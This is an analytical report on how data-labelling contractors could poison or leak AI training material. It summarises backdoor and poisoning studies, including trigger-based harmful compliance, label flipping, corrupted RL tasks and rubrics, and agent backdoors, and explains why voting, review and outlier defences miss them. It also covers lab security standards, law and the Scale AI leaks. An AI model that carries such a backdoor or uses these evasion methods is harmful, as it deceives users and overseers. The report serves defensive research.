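These early experiments measure corruption as a share of the data. If an attack's success depends on that share, a lab can protect itself by collecting more data. Five per cent of the 33,000 prompts that InstructGPT's labellers ranked is 1,650, but 5 per cent of a million is 50,000, which would be a lot for a few people to corrupt.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of corrupted examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Their best-known result concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 corrupted documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce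 gibberish after a trigger, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

Labellers don't usually supply pretraining text, so the fine-tuning results are more relevant to them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which labs often buy from contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of corrupted examples largely determined whether the attack worked. For Llama, this held even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

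A labeller who writes example answers might therefore need no more corrupted answers to compromise a large dataset than a small one. It is less clear whether this applies to preference labels, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They note that earlier studies of attacks after pretraining had not varied the mix of clean and corrupted data. The little evidence from Rando and Tramèr suggests that the proportion of corrupted preference data matters, not just the amount. Training twice on data that was 3 per cent corrupted exposed the chatbot to more corrupted prompts in total than training once on data that was 5 per cent corrupted, but produced a weaker backdoor.

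Choosing labels carefully could also reduce the number an attacker needs to flip. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a labeller who can change a preference but not the prompt or the answers. It presents a method for finding a smaller set of flipped labels that would produce the same reward model. However, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the effect of a flipped preference on the finished model is indirect and hard to predict. Planning an efficient attack probably also requires seeing the whole dataset. An ordinary labeller sees only a small part of it, but a manager at the vendor might see much more.

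None of Souly and colleagues' attacks ran all the way from corrupted data to a finished product. Their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training, and in another test a backdoor slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested the whole process for an agent, a model that carries out actions such as typing commands on a computer. Only the pretraining data was corrupted, and the model then went through the usual later training. The paper reports that the attack succeeded more often in larger models, and that ordinary-looking file paths could trigger it. This makes it less safe to assume that later training will remove a backdoor, though the attacker in that experiment was somebody who plants text on the web rather than a labeller.

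### Corrupted tasks and rubrics

Labs increasingly buy tasks that are scored automatically, with no human preference to falsify, but these tasks can still carry a backdoor. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 corrupted tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming, about 2 per cent on average. They left the scoring program unchanged. Each corrupted task combined a normal problem with a harmful request, and the model was more likely to earn the reward for the problem if it also complied with the request.

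The researchers tried this attack on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger present, the trained models gave harmful answers 60 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 9 to 25 per cent for the original models. On ordinary problems, the trained models did about as well as models trained on clean tasks. A lab that buys a reinforcement-learning environment therefore has to inspect the environment's tasks as well as its scorer. A simple inspection might have caught this attack, since harmful requests look out of place among mathematics problems. They would be harder to spot in data meant to teach a model to refuse, where they are normal.

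Automatic scoring can also fail to remove an existing backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers trained agents on examples of completed tasks, 5 per cent of which included a malicious action. They then trained one of these agents further, using reinforcement learning with clean scoring. Its task success rate rose from 35.4 to 44.6 per cent, but the backdoor still worked 99.7 per cent of the time. The scorer only checked whether the agent had finished the task, so an agent that finished it got full marks even if it also did something malicious.

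There appears to be no published experiment with deliberately corrupted rubrics, but an accidental case suggests what such a rubric could do. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a rubric that gave 90 per cent of its marks for including something, such as a particular medical fact. Training on it made the model's answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. A grader using the rubric preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78 per cent. A saboteur could write a similar rubric in which every criterion looked sensible, and a reviewer who approved the criteria one by one could easily miss the problem.

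*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes testing a rubric before training on it. A program writes bad answers that satisfy the rubric, confirms that they are bad, and revises the rubric until they score lower. It then repeats the process on the new version. The method is meant for rubrics written by AI, but a lab could try it on rubrics from contractors too. It would work only for faults that the program can recognise, which might not include an expert's subtle error.

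### Three raters and a majority vote

The oldest protection is to ask several people the same question. Suppose that a fraction *f* of raters collude, and that the lab gives each item to three raters chosen at random and accepts the majority answer. The colluders control the result if they hold at least two of the three places. The chance of exactly two is 3*f*²(1 − *f*), and the chance of three is *f*³. Together these make

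3*f*² − 2*f*³

If 5 per cent of raters collude, they control about 0.7 per cent of items, compared with 5 per cent if each item had only one rater. To control 5 per cent of items, about 13.5 per cent of raters would have to collude.

Random assignment helps even more against a trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the saboteur writes the prompt and also judges the answers. If three random raters judged the answers instead, colluders would control only 0.7 per cent of the comparisons that contained the trigger, and the honest labels on the rest would train the reward model to ignore it. Even one randomly chosen rater would leave 95 per cent of those labels honest, so separating prompt-writing from judging provides much of the benefit without paying three raters.

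The formula assumes that honest raters always agree, which they don't. If they agreed 73 per cent of the time, like InstructGPT's screened labellers, a single colluder alongside two honest raters would decide the outcome on about 27 per cent of items. With 5 per cent of raters colluding, a panel has exactly one colluder 13.5 per cent of the time, which adds another 3.7 per cent of items. Colluders would then control about 4.4 per cent of items in total, only slightly less than the 5 per cent they would control with one rater per item. The extra items are close calls, which are less useful for teaching a model something outrageous, but a patient attacker might want them because false labels on them are less noticeable. Fu and colleagues favoured pairs of answers that were similar in overall quality for their label-swapping test for this reason.

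The protection from having three people rate each item can disappear completely if one vendor supplies all three. The raters might share a manager or a chat channel, or one person might be using several rented accounts. Somebody who controls the assignments can also put colluders on the same items. Colluders who do 5 per cent of all ratings could then supply two of the three ratings on 7.5 per cent of items, whereas they would control only 5 per cent of items if each had a single rater. Using three vendors would make this harder, as long as they don't recruit the same people.

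Duplication also does nothing for work that only one person does. At Mercor's average pay of $111 an hour, three experts writing the same rubric would cost $333 for each hour of work, and they would probably write three different rubrics. A lab is more likely to have a second expert check a sample. If the reviewer examines a random share *s* of the items and recognises a false one with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one of *m* false items is

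1 − (1 − *sd*)^*m*

If a reviewer checked 2 per cent of the work and recognised every false item, the chance of catching a saboteur who had planted 200 of them would be 98 per cent. If the reviewer recognised only one false item in ten, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. The lower figure may be more realistic for expert work, because a saboteur would try to plant mistakes that another expert would miss.

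### Other defences

Vendors can mix in hidden test items that look like normal work but have known answers. These should catch people who click at random. They are much less likely to catch a saboteur who answers honestly unless a trigger appears, because the vendor doesn't know the trigger and so won't include it in the test. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often hidden items catch deliberate sabotage.

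Outlier detection, which looks for unusual work or unusual workers, does poorly against carefully made poisoned data. Baumgärtner and colleagues found their planted answers so similar to the originals in wording and meaning that they considered automatic detection ineffective. The corrupted reward models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary comparisons.

Removing unusual workers also has drawbacks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people whose ratings were inconsistent. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A lab that did this to catch saboteurs would change what its model learned, even if there were no saboteurs. The filter might also miss a disciplined saboteur, who could be more consistent than an honest but bored colleague.

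Provenance records list who wrote or judged each item, and when. If a lab suspects someone of sabotage, it can use them to find everything else that person produced and retrain without it, though the records can't prove that a label is false. Fu and colleagues note that model owners usually lack a full record of where their preference data came from. A vendor that hides its workers' identities would need to give the lab at least a stable code for each worker. Verifying who each worker is would require a separate check.

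Records also help a lab keep its data sources apart. Baumgärtner and colleagues had corrupted both the chatbot's example answers and the reward model's comparisons. When they used a clean reward model to select from the corrupted chatbot's answers, few of the selected answers mentioned the target unless most of the candidates did. They therefore suggest getting the two kinds of data from different sources. They tested this only by reranking answers and did not retrain the chatbot with the clean reward model, so the result is encouraging but incomplete. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers attacks at successive stages of training. A vendor that sells a lab both example answers and preference labels would be well placed to carry out such an attack.

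Changing the training method has helped only a little so far. In one of Fu and colleagues' comparisons, standard direct preference optimization lost an average of 30 points to an attack. A version designed for noisy labels lost 28.6, and the best alternative lost 22.7. A method built for random mistakes may not handle sabotage, because random mistakes partly cancel out while a saboteur's labels all push the model the same way. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a method designed for deliberate flips.

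### Sabotage and carelessness

No lab appears to have publicly confirmed that a labeller deliberately poisoned one of its frontier models. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a good backdoor is hard to notice and a lab that found one would have reasons not to disclose it. The experiments show that people with the right access could corrupt small models, but not how often anyone tries.

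Some people want to damage AI models in this way. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies, but nobody has confirmed this. The project targets text from the web, and there is no sign that it involves labellers.

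Bad work from labellers is common, but most of it has more ordinary explanations than sabotage. The Mercor contractor who used chatbots to write her prompts was trying to meet a deadline, and the low-quality submissions reported at Scale AI aren't evidence of sabotage either. Careless work can still harm a model, and it may not look random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters leaned in particular directions, so a suspicious pattern in somebody's labels does not prove intent to cause harm. False labels that appeared only alongside an unusual phrase would be much harder to explain as carelessness.

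## Security rules for labs and what they say about outside workers, 2024 to 2026

Security rules for frontier labs mostly protect model weights. Much less of their text covers the rubrics, preference data and user conversations that labs share with vendors. A lab could follow most of these rules closely and still have its training instructions leak from a contractor's laptop.

### Five levels of security

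Much of the later work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The report sorts attackers into five categories, from amateurs to the most capable states, and describes the security a lab would need to stop each. A lab at Security Level 3, or SL3, can probably stop attackers in the third category and below.

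| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about staff | What it asks about suppliers and other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic training, no shared accounts, least privilege | Check the reputation of important software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular training and fake phishing emails | The security team reviews every new supplier |
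| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Background checks for all employees, with repeat screening every six months for those who can reach weights or sensitive systems | Suppliers that could reach sensitive material must match the lab's security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Closer monitoring of people with direct access to weights, and occasional integrity tests | No third party may access the weights, and the lab vets its investors |
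| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works alone on systems that hold weights | Software comes from inside the lab or from an extremely reliable source |

These are rough benchmarks, and RAND did not intend them as a standard for certifying labs. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

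RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a lab at SL2, but its framework doesn't require defences against them until SL3. It groups insiders with crime syndicates at that level because the two cost about the same to stop. The measures needed against each only partly overlap, so a lab with excellent defences against hackers could still be vulnerable to its own staff.

SL3 calls for background checks on employees and covers most contractors through its rule on suppliers. A lab must confirm that a supplier's security matches its own if the supplier's employees, code or services could access weights or other sensitive material. Read literally, this covers a labelling vendor that holds rubrics. To match the lab's security, a vendor such as Mercor would presumably have to check the backgrounds of all of its thousands of workers. The rule gives no method for confirming this when the workforce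 changes with every project.

Two breaches cited by RAND support being this strict with suppliers. In the breach of the US government's personnel office, attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of background-check forms. In 2022, attackers got into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, through one of its vendors, which put 366 of Okta's customers at risk. A lab in the same position as those customers would have been at risk from a breach at its supplier's supplier.

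Spies can also recruit insiders without revealing who they are. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as a company offering money to try out a new product, or invent a cause that the employee already believes in. Data labellers may be especially easy to fool because they are used to working for clients whose names they never learn. A fake project that asked for "something like your last rubric" might not seem strange to them.

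Few outsiders should have any access to the weights. At SL3, no third-party service has access, and only 20 people can make copies. Another 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 can run their own code on them if the output is limited. SL4 bars third parties completely, so a lab would break the rule if it let an outside evaluator hold a copy of an unreleased model, but probably not if the evaluator only sent prompts to the model.

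### Why the rules concentrate on weights

RAND left out training data and source code for two reasons. Weights are the product of everything a lab has spent on data, computing power and research, and their large size makes them easier to protect. Training data is harder to protect, partly because labs often collect it from public sources or buy it from other companies, and so don't have sole control of it. Labs also lack sole control of data that a vendor makes and stores for them.

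The advantage of size is easy to calculate. One of the suggestions for SL3 is a server that lets researchers run any code they like on the weights but sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a one-terabyte model at that speed would take

10¹² bytes ÷ (4 × 10⁵ bytes per hour) = 2.5 million hours

or about 285 years. A thief might settle for a rougher copy that stores each weight at a quarter of the original precision, but this would still take 71 years. A 20-kilobyte rubric would take three minutes. Limits on output are therefore very good protection for weights and almost useless for written instructions.

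*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the same organisation as the first report, covers a subject that report left out, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. This knowledge is valuable because, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. It is also easy to leak, because some techniques fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation.

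They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. They also propose five security levels for insights, which a lab would add to its protection for weights. Level 3 introduces formal data classification, controls on insiders and checks on suppliers. A lab could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques, for example. The experts they consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could plausibly get secrets out of people, so a lab can't assume that only foreign spies will approach its contractors.

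This helps with some of what vendors hold. A rubric that showed how a lab trains its models to reason might count as an insight, but preference labels and user conversations would not, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cover only algorithms and treat data as a separate ingredient of AI. Neither report sets out levels of protection for data.

### Work towards the highest level

In 2024, RAND considered Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible with the technology then available. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes how the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, works with more than 50 participants from AI labs, government, data centres and chip suppliers to make it achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard and has 43 controls. It starts with buildings, hardware and staffing, which take years to arrange, and aims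 for SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Part of the goal may be closer than that. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could already build SL5 data centres for running finished models, using proven technology. This claim is narrower than saying a whole lab could reach SL5, because researchers who train and study models need much more flexible access than customers who only use them.

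A July 2026 workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists talks on SL5 and a proposed SL3 standard. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the same month, recommends basic protections for the buildings and machines that train and run models. Most labellers never use those machines directly, so these protections would do little for material on a vendor's own systems.

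Proposals on staffing are more relevant to outside workers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that the US government warn labs about the methods foreign states use against lab staff, and help labs obtain facility clearances, which allow a company to handle classified information. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the researchers behind the original levels, includes personnel security in a proposed national programme. Clearances might suit a small group of evaluators or engineers, but they would be hard to extend to thousands of labellers in many countries, some of whom join a project within hours of being invited.

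### What the labs promise

The labs also publish their own security policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets stricter requirements for more dangerous models. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard's security requirements are meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights.

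That same month, the company narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to protect against. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's changelog (2026). Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who lacked such access.

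A labeller who can't reach those systems would therefore be a basic insider, if the policy counts a vendor's worker as an insider. The standard did not cover theft by an engineer who could request access to the weights, even one acting without help from a foreign state. This makes ASL-3 weaker than SL3 on insiders, since SL3 is supposed to stop a disgruntled employee who works with the weights. Some people have to work with the weights, and it is better to admit that a safeguard may not stop them than to promise that it will, but the exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

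In practice, Anthropic did take outside workers into account. In 2024, it published a non-binding list of planned controls that included temporary access to weights, approval by more than one person, and simulated attacks by insiders. The list's supplier controls, such as scanning outside code before anyone installs it, focus on the software and hardware the company buys and do not specifically cover labelling vendors.

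Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026 and was a complete rewrite. The policy is still voluntary, according to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026). It now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026). Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of goals, including security goals.

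A roadmap can give outsiders more detail about future security work, but the company can revise it. Anthropic updated its roadmap in April 2026 after meeting two goals, neither of which concerned vendors. Its summaries of the policy changes from version 3.0 to version 3.3, issued in May 2026, do not mention contractors. Version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports, which could lead to closer scrutiny of the company's security claims.

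The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the five security levels directly. It recommends roughly SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The framework mainly covers weight theft and has no separate rules for labelling vendors. But a lab that follows it at SL3 or above would also take on the benchmark's requirement that suppliers match the lab's own security.

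The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" capability level. Its suggested controls include limiting access to what each job requires and protecting the software supply chain. These could apply to a staffing-firm worker with an OpenAI account, but they are much less specific about how a vendor must handle rubrics or conversations on its own computers.

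### European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

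The safety and security chapter is unusually direct about contractors, asking for background checks on both employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that ability. It also asks for checks on people with access to the systems that control who can reach the weights. An agency worker who resets passwords at a lab might therefore need a check, while a labeller who writes rubrics in a vendor environment normally wouldn't.

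Each company that signs must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and the list must include insiders. The chapter also calls for training on how to recognise and report insider threats, and for checks of training data for signs of tampering, so it covers sabotage as well as theft. The checks apply to data from vendors, but the experiments on poisoned labels suggest they could easily miss a careful attack. The code doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers or a required detection rate.

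A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning about it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that hasn't signed the code still has to show that its security is adequate, because the Commission enforces the AI Act rather than the code.

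The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, separately protects user conversations. A lab that sends personal data to a vendor for processing needs a contract that governs how the vendor handles it. The vendor also needs the lab's permission before passing the data to another processor. The law still covers a conversation with the usernames removed if somebody could identify the person from what remains. It doesn't protect a rubric that contains no personal information, however valuable the rubric is to the lab.

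### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", a phrase broad enough to include a contractor who steals a model. But the law lets each company choose its own security measures, and this provision doesn't protect rubrics, preference data or conversations.

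Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company puts it in the framework. The penalty could also discourage companies from making detailed promises about vendors. A company that promised to audit every labelling firm could face a penalty for missing one, a risk it could avoid by promising nothing.

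The duty to report security incidents is also narrow. Under SB 53, a company normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or injury. A leak of confidential training instructions, however large, wouldn't count, though other laws might require the company to notify people whose personal information had leaked.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and it also requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than SB 53's, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does no more than SB 53 to protect training data on a vendor's computers.

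### Contractors who report problems

Outside workers may be the first to notice that a vendor has left files open or that colleagues are sharing accounts. Whether they can safely report this depends on where they work and how the law classifies them. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against "covered employees", meaning employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft included contractors, but the final wording seems to leave out freelance labellers and probably evaluators employed by another organisation.

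Some labellers argue in court that vendors should have classified them as employees. Winning probably wouldn't give them SB 53's whistleblower protections, because those cover lab employees who manage catastrophic risks, and the labellers would be vendor employees who grade answers. California's general whistleblower law might protect them if they reported a violation of another law.

New York gives contractors more protection, through its Labor Law rather than the RAISE Act. The Labor Law covers independent contractors who aren't themselves employers, and protects them when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An open folder of rubrics might be neither, so a contractor who reported it could still lose the work.

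The EU's whistleblower directive extends further down the supply chain, to self-employed people and those who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. It would help a labeller in Ireland more than one in Kenya, who might struggle to enforce EU protections against a local employer.

### General supplier standards

Labs can fill some of these gaps by writing older security standards into their contracts. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls originally meant for US government systems. Its control on external personnel, PS-7, requires an organisation to set security requirements for outside workers, make their employers follow them, and check that they do. The employer must also report when someone with a credential or system access leaves or changes jobs, by a deadline the organisation sets. For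 a vendor that can end a project overnight, a deadline of one day would be much safer than a month.

NIST SP 800-161 covers the wider supply chain. It advises organisations to identify the suppliers they depend on, assess the risks, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. A lab that followed it would ask who supplies its vendor with recruiters, time-tracking software and cloud storage. Neither publication automatically binds a private lab or its vendors, but a contract can require them to comply.

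ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must assess its risks, choose suitable controls and have an outside auditor inspect the system. The controls include screening staff and setting security terms for suppliers. A certificate covers only the part of the business named in its scope. A vendor's scope might include its head office and main platform but not the tools used on one client's project, so buyers need to read the scope as well as the certificate.

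A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, while confidentiality, privacy, availability and reliable processing are optional. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months to a year. For a labelling vendor, a Type 2 report that includes confidentiality is much more useful than a Type 1 report on security alone.

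Even a good report doesn't prove that nobody can steal a client's data. Auditors usually test samples. Suppose that 1,000 contractors left during the year and the vendor forgot to close 20 of their accounts. An auditor who checked 25 leavers at random would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one open account. The report may also exclude the vendor's own suppliers, and its conclusions can depend on the client doing certain things itself, such as telling the vendor when to remove someone from a project.

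SOC 2 also doesn't measure whether workers are honest or whether their labels are accurate. A SOC 2 report can show that a vendor had a process for checking identities and that the auditor saw it working, but not that the person who passed the check is the one doing the work. A lab that relies on the report still has to decide who may see its most sensitive instructions.

The table compares the main rules. The company policies are the dated versions described above.

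| Rule | Protected asset | Treatment of contractors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security levels SL1 to SL5 | Mainly weights; the SL3 supplier rule also covers other sensitive material | From SL3, suppliers with access must match the lab's security | None; voluntary benchmark |
| Responsible Scaling Policy: ASL-3 security standard, version 2.2 | Weights | Covers basic insiders; excludes sophisticated and state-compromised ones | Company policy |
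| Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Mainly weights | No separate rules for labelling vendors | Company policy |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | High-capability models and related systems | General limits on access; little detail on vendors | Company policy |
| EU Code of Practice, security chapter | Models, especially unreleased weights, and their infrastructure | Background checks for those who may gain access to unreleased weights | Voluntary code; fines under the AI Act |
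| General Data Protection Regulation | Personal data, including data held by vendors | Contract required; permission needed for further processors | National data protection authorities |
| SB 53 | Unreleased weights | Covers theft by insiders or outsiders; whistleblower section limited to certain employees | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Unreleased weights | Similar to SB 53; whistleblower protection comes from the Labor Law | State penalties; up to $3 million for repeat violations |
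| NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-161 | Whatever systems and information the organisation includes | Requirements for outside staff, suppliers and subcontractors | By contract, or by law for some government work |
| ISO 27001 | Information within the certificate's scope | Staff screening and supplier terms, chosen according to risk | Loss of certificate; contract terms |
| SOC 2 | Systems and criteria named in the report | Depends on the vendor's controls and the report's scope | No direct penalty; contract terms |

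## Leaks and conflicts of interest at labelling vendors, 2025

On 18 June 2025, the data-labelling vendor Scale AI tried to reassure customers that it kept each customer's data isolated and met SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services (Lennon and Levinson, 2025, *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*). About a week later, Business Insider reported that anyone with the right link could open Scale's confidential instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects.

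The certificates don't rule this out, because a project manager's Google Docs may fall outside what the auditors checked.

### Why an open link was convenient

The owner of a Google Docs file chooses who can open it. If the owner restricts the file, Google checks each visitor's account against a list of approved people. If the owner chooses "anyone with the link", Google skips this check, and anyone who has the web address can open the file. The owner also decides whether visitors can edit the file or only read it.

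Strangers can't realistically guess the document's address, because it contains a long string of characters. Even 25 random characters with 64 possible values each would give about 10⁴⁵ combinations. They get in when somebody forwards the link, posts it on a forum or leaves it in another open file, so one open document can lead to many others.

Open links are convenient for a vendor whose workforce keeps changing. Scale's spreadsheets listed contractors under personal Gmail addresses, so a manager who restricted a file to named people would have had to add each new contractor and remove everyone who left. A manager using an open link only had to post it once. Contractors called the system "incredibly janky", according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025), a summary of Business Insider's findings.

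The weakness grows with turnover, because a link keeps working after a contractor leaves. Suppose a project has 300 places and replaces half its workers every month. After a year, not counting anyone the workers sent the link to, 300 + 12 × 150 = 2,100 people have had it, seven times as many as still need it.

### What Business Insider found

Business Insider's reporters reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google projects, with instructions for contractors on fixing problems with its chatbot Bard, such as trouble answering complex questions. Scale had tried to hide the client's identity, but some files still carried Google's branding. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, so the manuals may have been more than a year old, but a competitor could still have learned from them how Google diagnosed and corrected its model's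 weaknesses.

The Meta files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak, along with standards for how expressive it should sound. The xAI files described at least ten projects. One, Project Xylophone, had 700 prompts meant to improve the chatbot's conversation on a wide range of topics. A competitor with those prompts could have paid its own contractors to answer them and saved the cost of writing them.

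Scale had also exposed information about thousands of its own contractors. Spreadsheets listed their Gmail addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was called "Good and Bad Folks", and others recorded pay disputes or named people Scale had banned by mistake. An attacker could have used these lists to steal credentials by posing as Scale, emailing a contractor about a real pay dispute and asking them to log in on a fake page.

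Some of the files were editable, which created a risk of sabotage as well as theft. A false instruction could do more damage than a single false label because it could lead hundreds of honest labellers to give the same wrong answer. Having three people rate each item wouldn't help if all three followed the altered manual. Google Docs normally keeps earlier versions of a file, so a manager who noticed a change could reverse it, but a small change to a long manual might go unnoticed for some time. There are no reports that anyone tried this.

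There is no public evidence that a competitor or criminal used the files. The reported material did not include model weights, source code or access to unreleased models. But people can open this kind of link without signing in, so Scale might never be able to identify everyone who read the documents.

Google and xAI declined to comment to Business Insider, and Meta did not respond. Scale said it was investigating and had "disabled any user’s ability to publicly share documents from Scale-managed systems". This was a sensible first step, but it could not recover copies people had already made, and the wording doesn't cover files that contractors kept in their own Google accounts.

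### Spam in Scale's work for Google

Scale also seems to have had trouble controlling who worked on its projects. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a report by *Inc.* magazine on Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. Internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 described large amounts of "spam", meaning gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot.

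Former workers blamed weak screening. One, who had managed a queue of submissions for Remotasks, a Scale-owned platform, told Inc. that there were no background checks and that nobody verified the degrees clients required. The same worker recalled Scale's allocation team assigning 800 spammers to a single team. Many spammers were reportedly paid anyway, and some returned after being banned by using a VPN to hide their location.

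Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had removed spam before anything reached customers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the documents, because Scale could have received a lot of spam and filtered out most of it. As a hypothetical example, if 20 per cent of submissions were spam and reviewers removed 90 per cent of it, about 2.4 per cent of the delivered work would still be spam. If they removed only half, the share would be 11 per cent. Nobody has published a measurement of how much spam Google received.

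The spammers apparently wanted easy money, but a spy or saboteur could have exploited the same weaknesses. Banning an account does not keep out a person who can return with a VPN. Some of Scale's memos told staff to refuse or remove contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, but a VPN can get around a country ban too, so the policy would mostly have kept out honest people from those countries. Supervisors were also advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT, but this would not have identified who submitted them.

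### Meta buys 49 per cent of Scale

Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale that June, which gave Scale's other customers a separate reason to worry. It paid $14.3 billion (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*), which values the whole company at about $29 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on "superintelligence", AI that would surpass people. Meta confirmed the investment and said the two companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models" (Daily Tribune, 2025).

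Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), so Meta can't use them to order Scale to hand over a customer's files. But Wang kept his seat on Scale's board while working for Meta, a main competitor of Scale's customers.

Google, Scale's largest customer, had decided to leave, according to five unnamed sources in Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, 17 per cent of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly pulling back. Google and Microsoft declined to comment, and xAI did not respond. Three of the sources said Google had been trying to use more vendors for over a year, so Meta's deal with Scale may only have hastened Google's departure.

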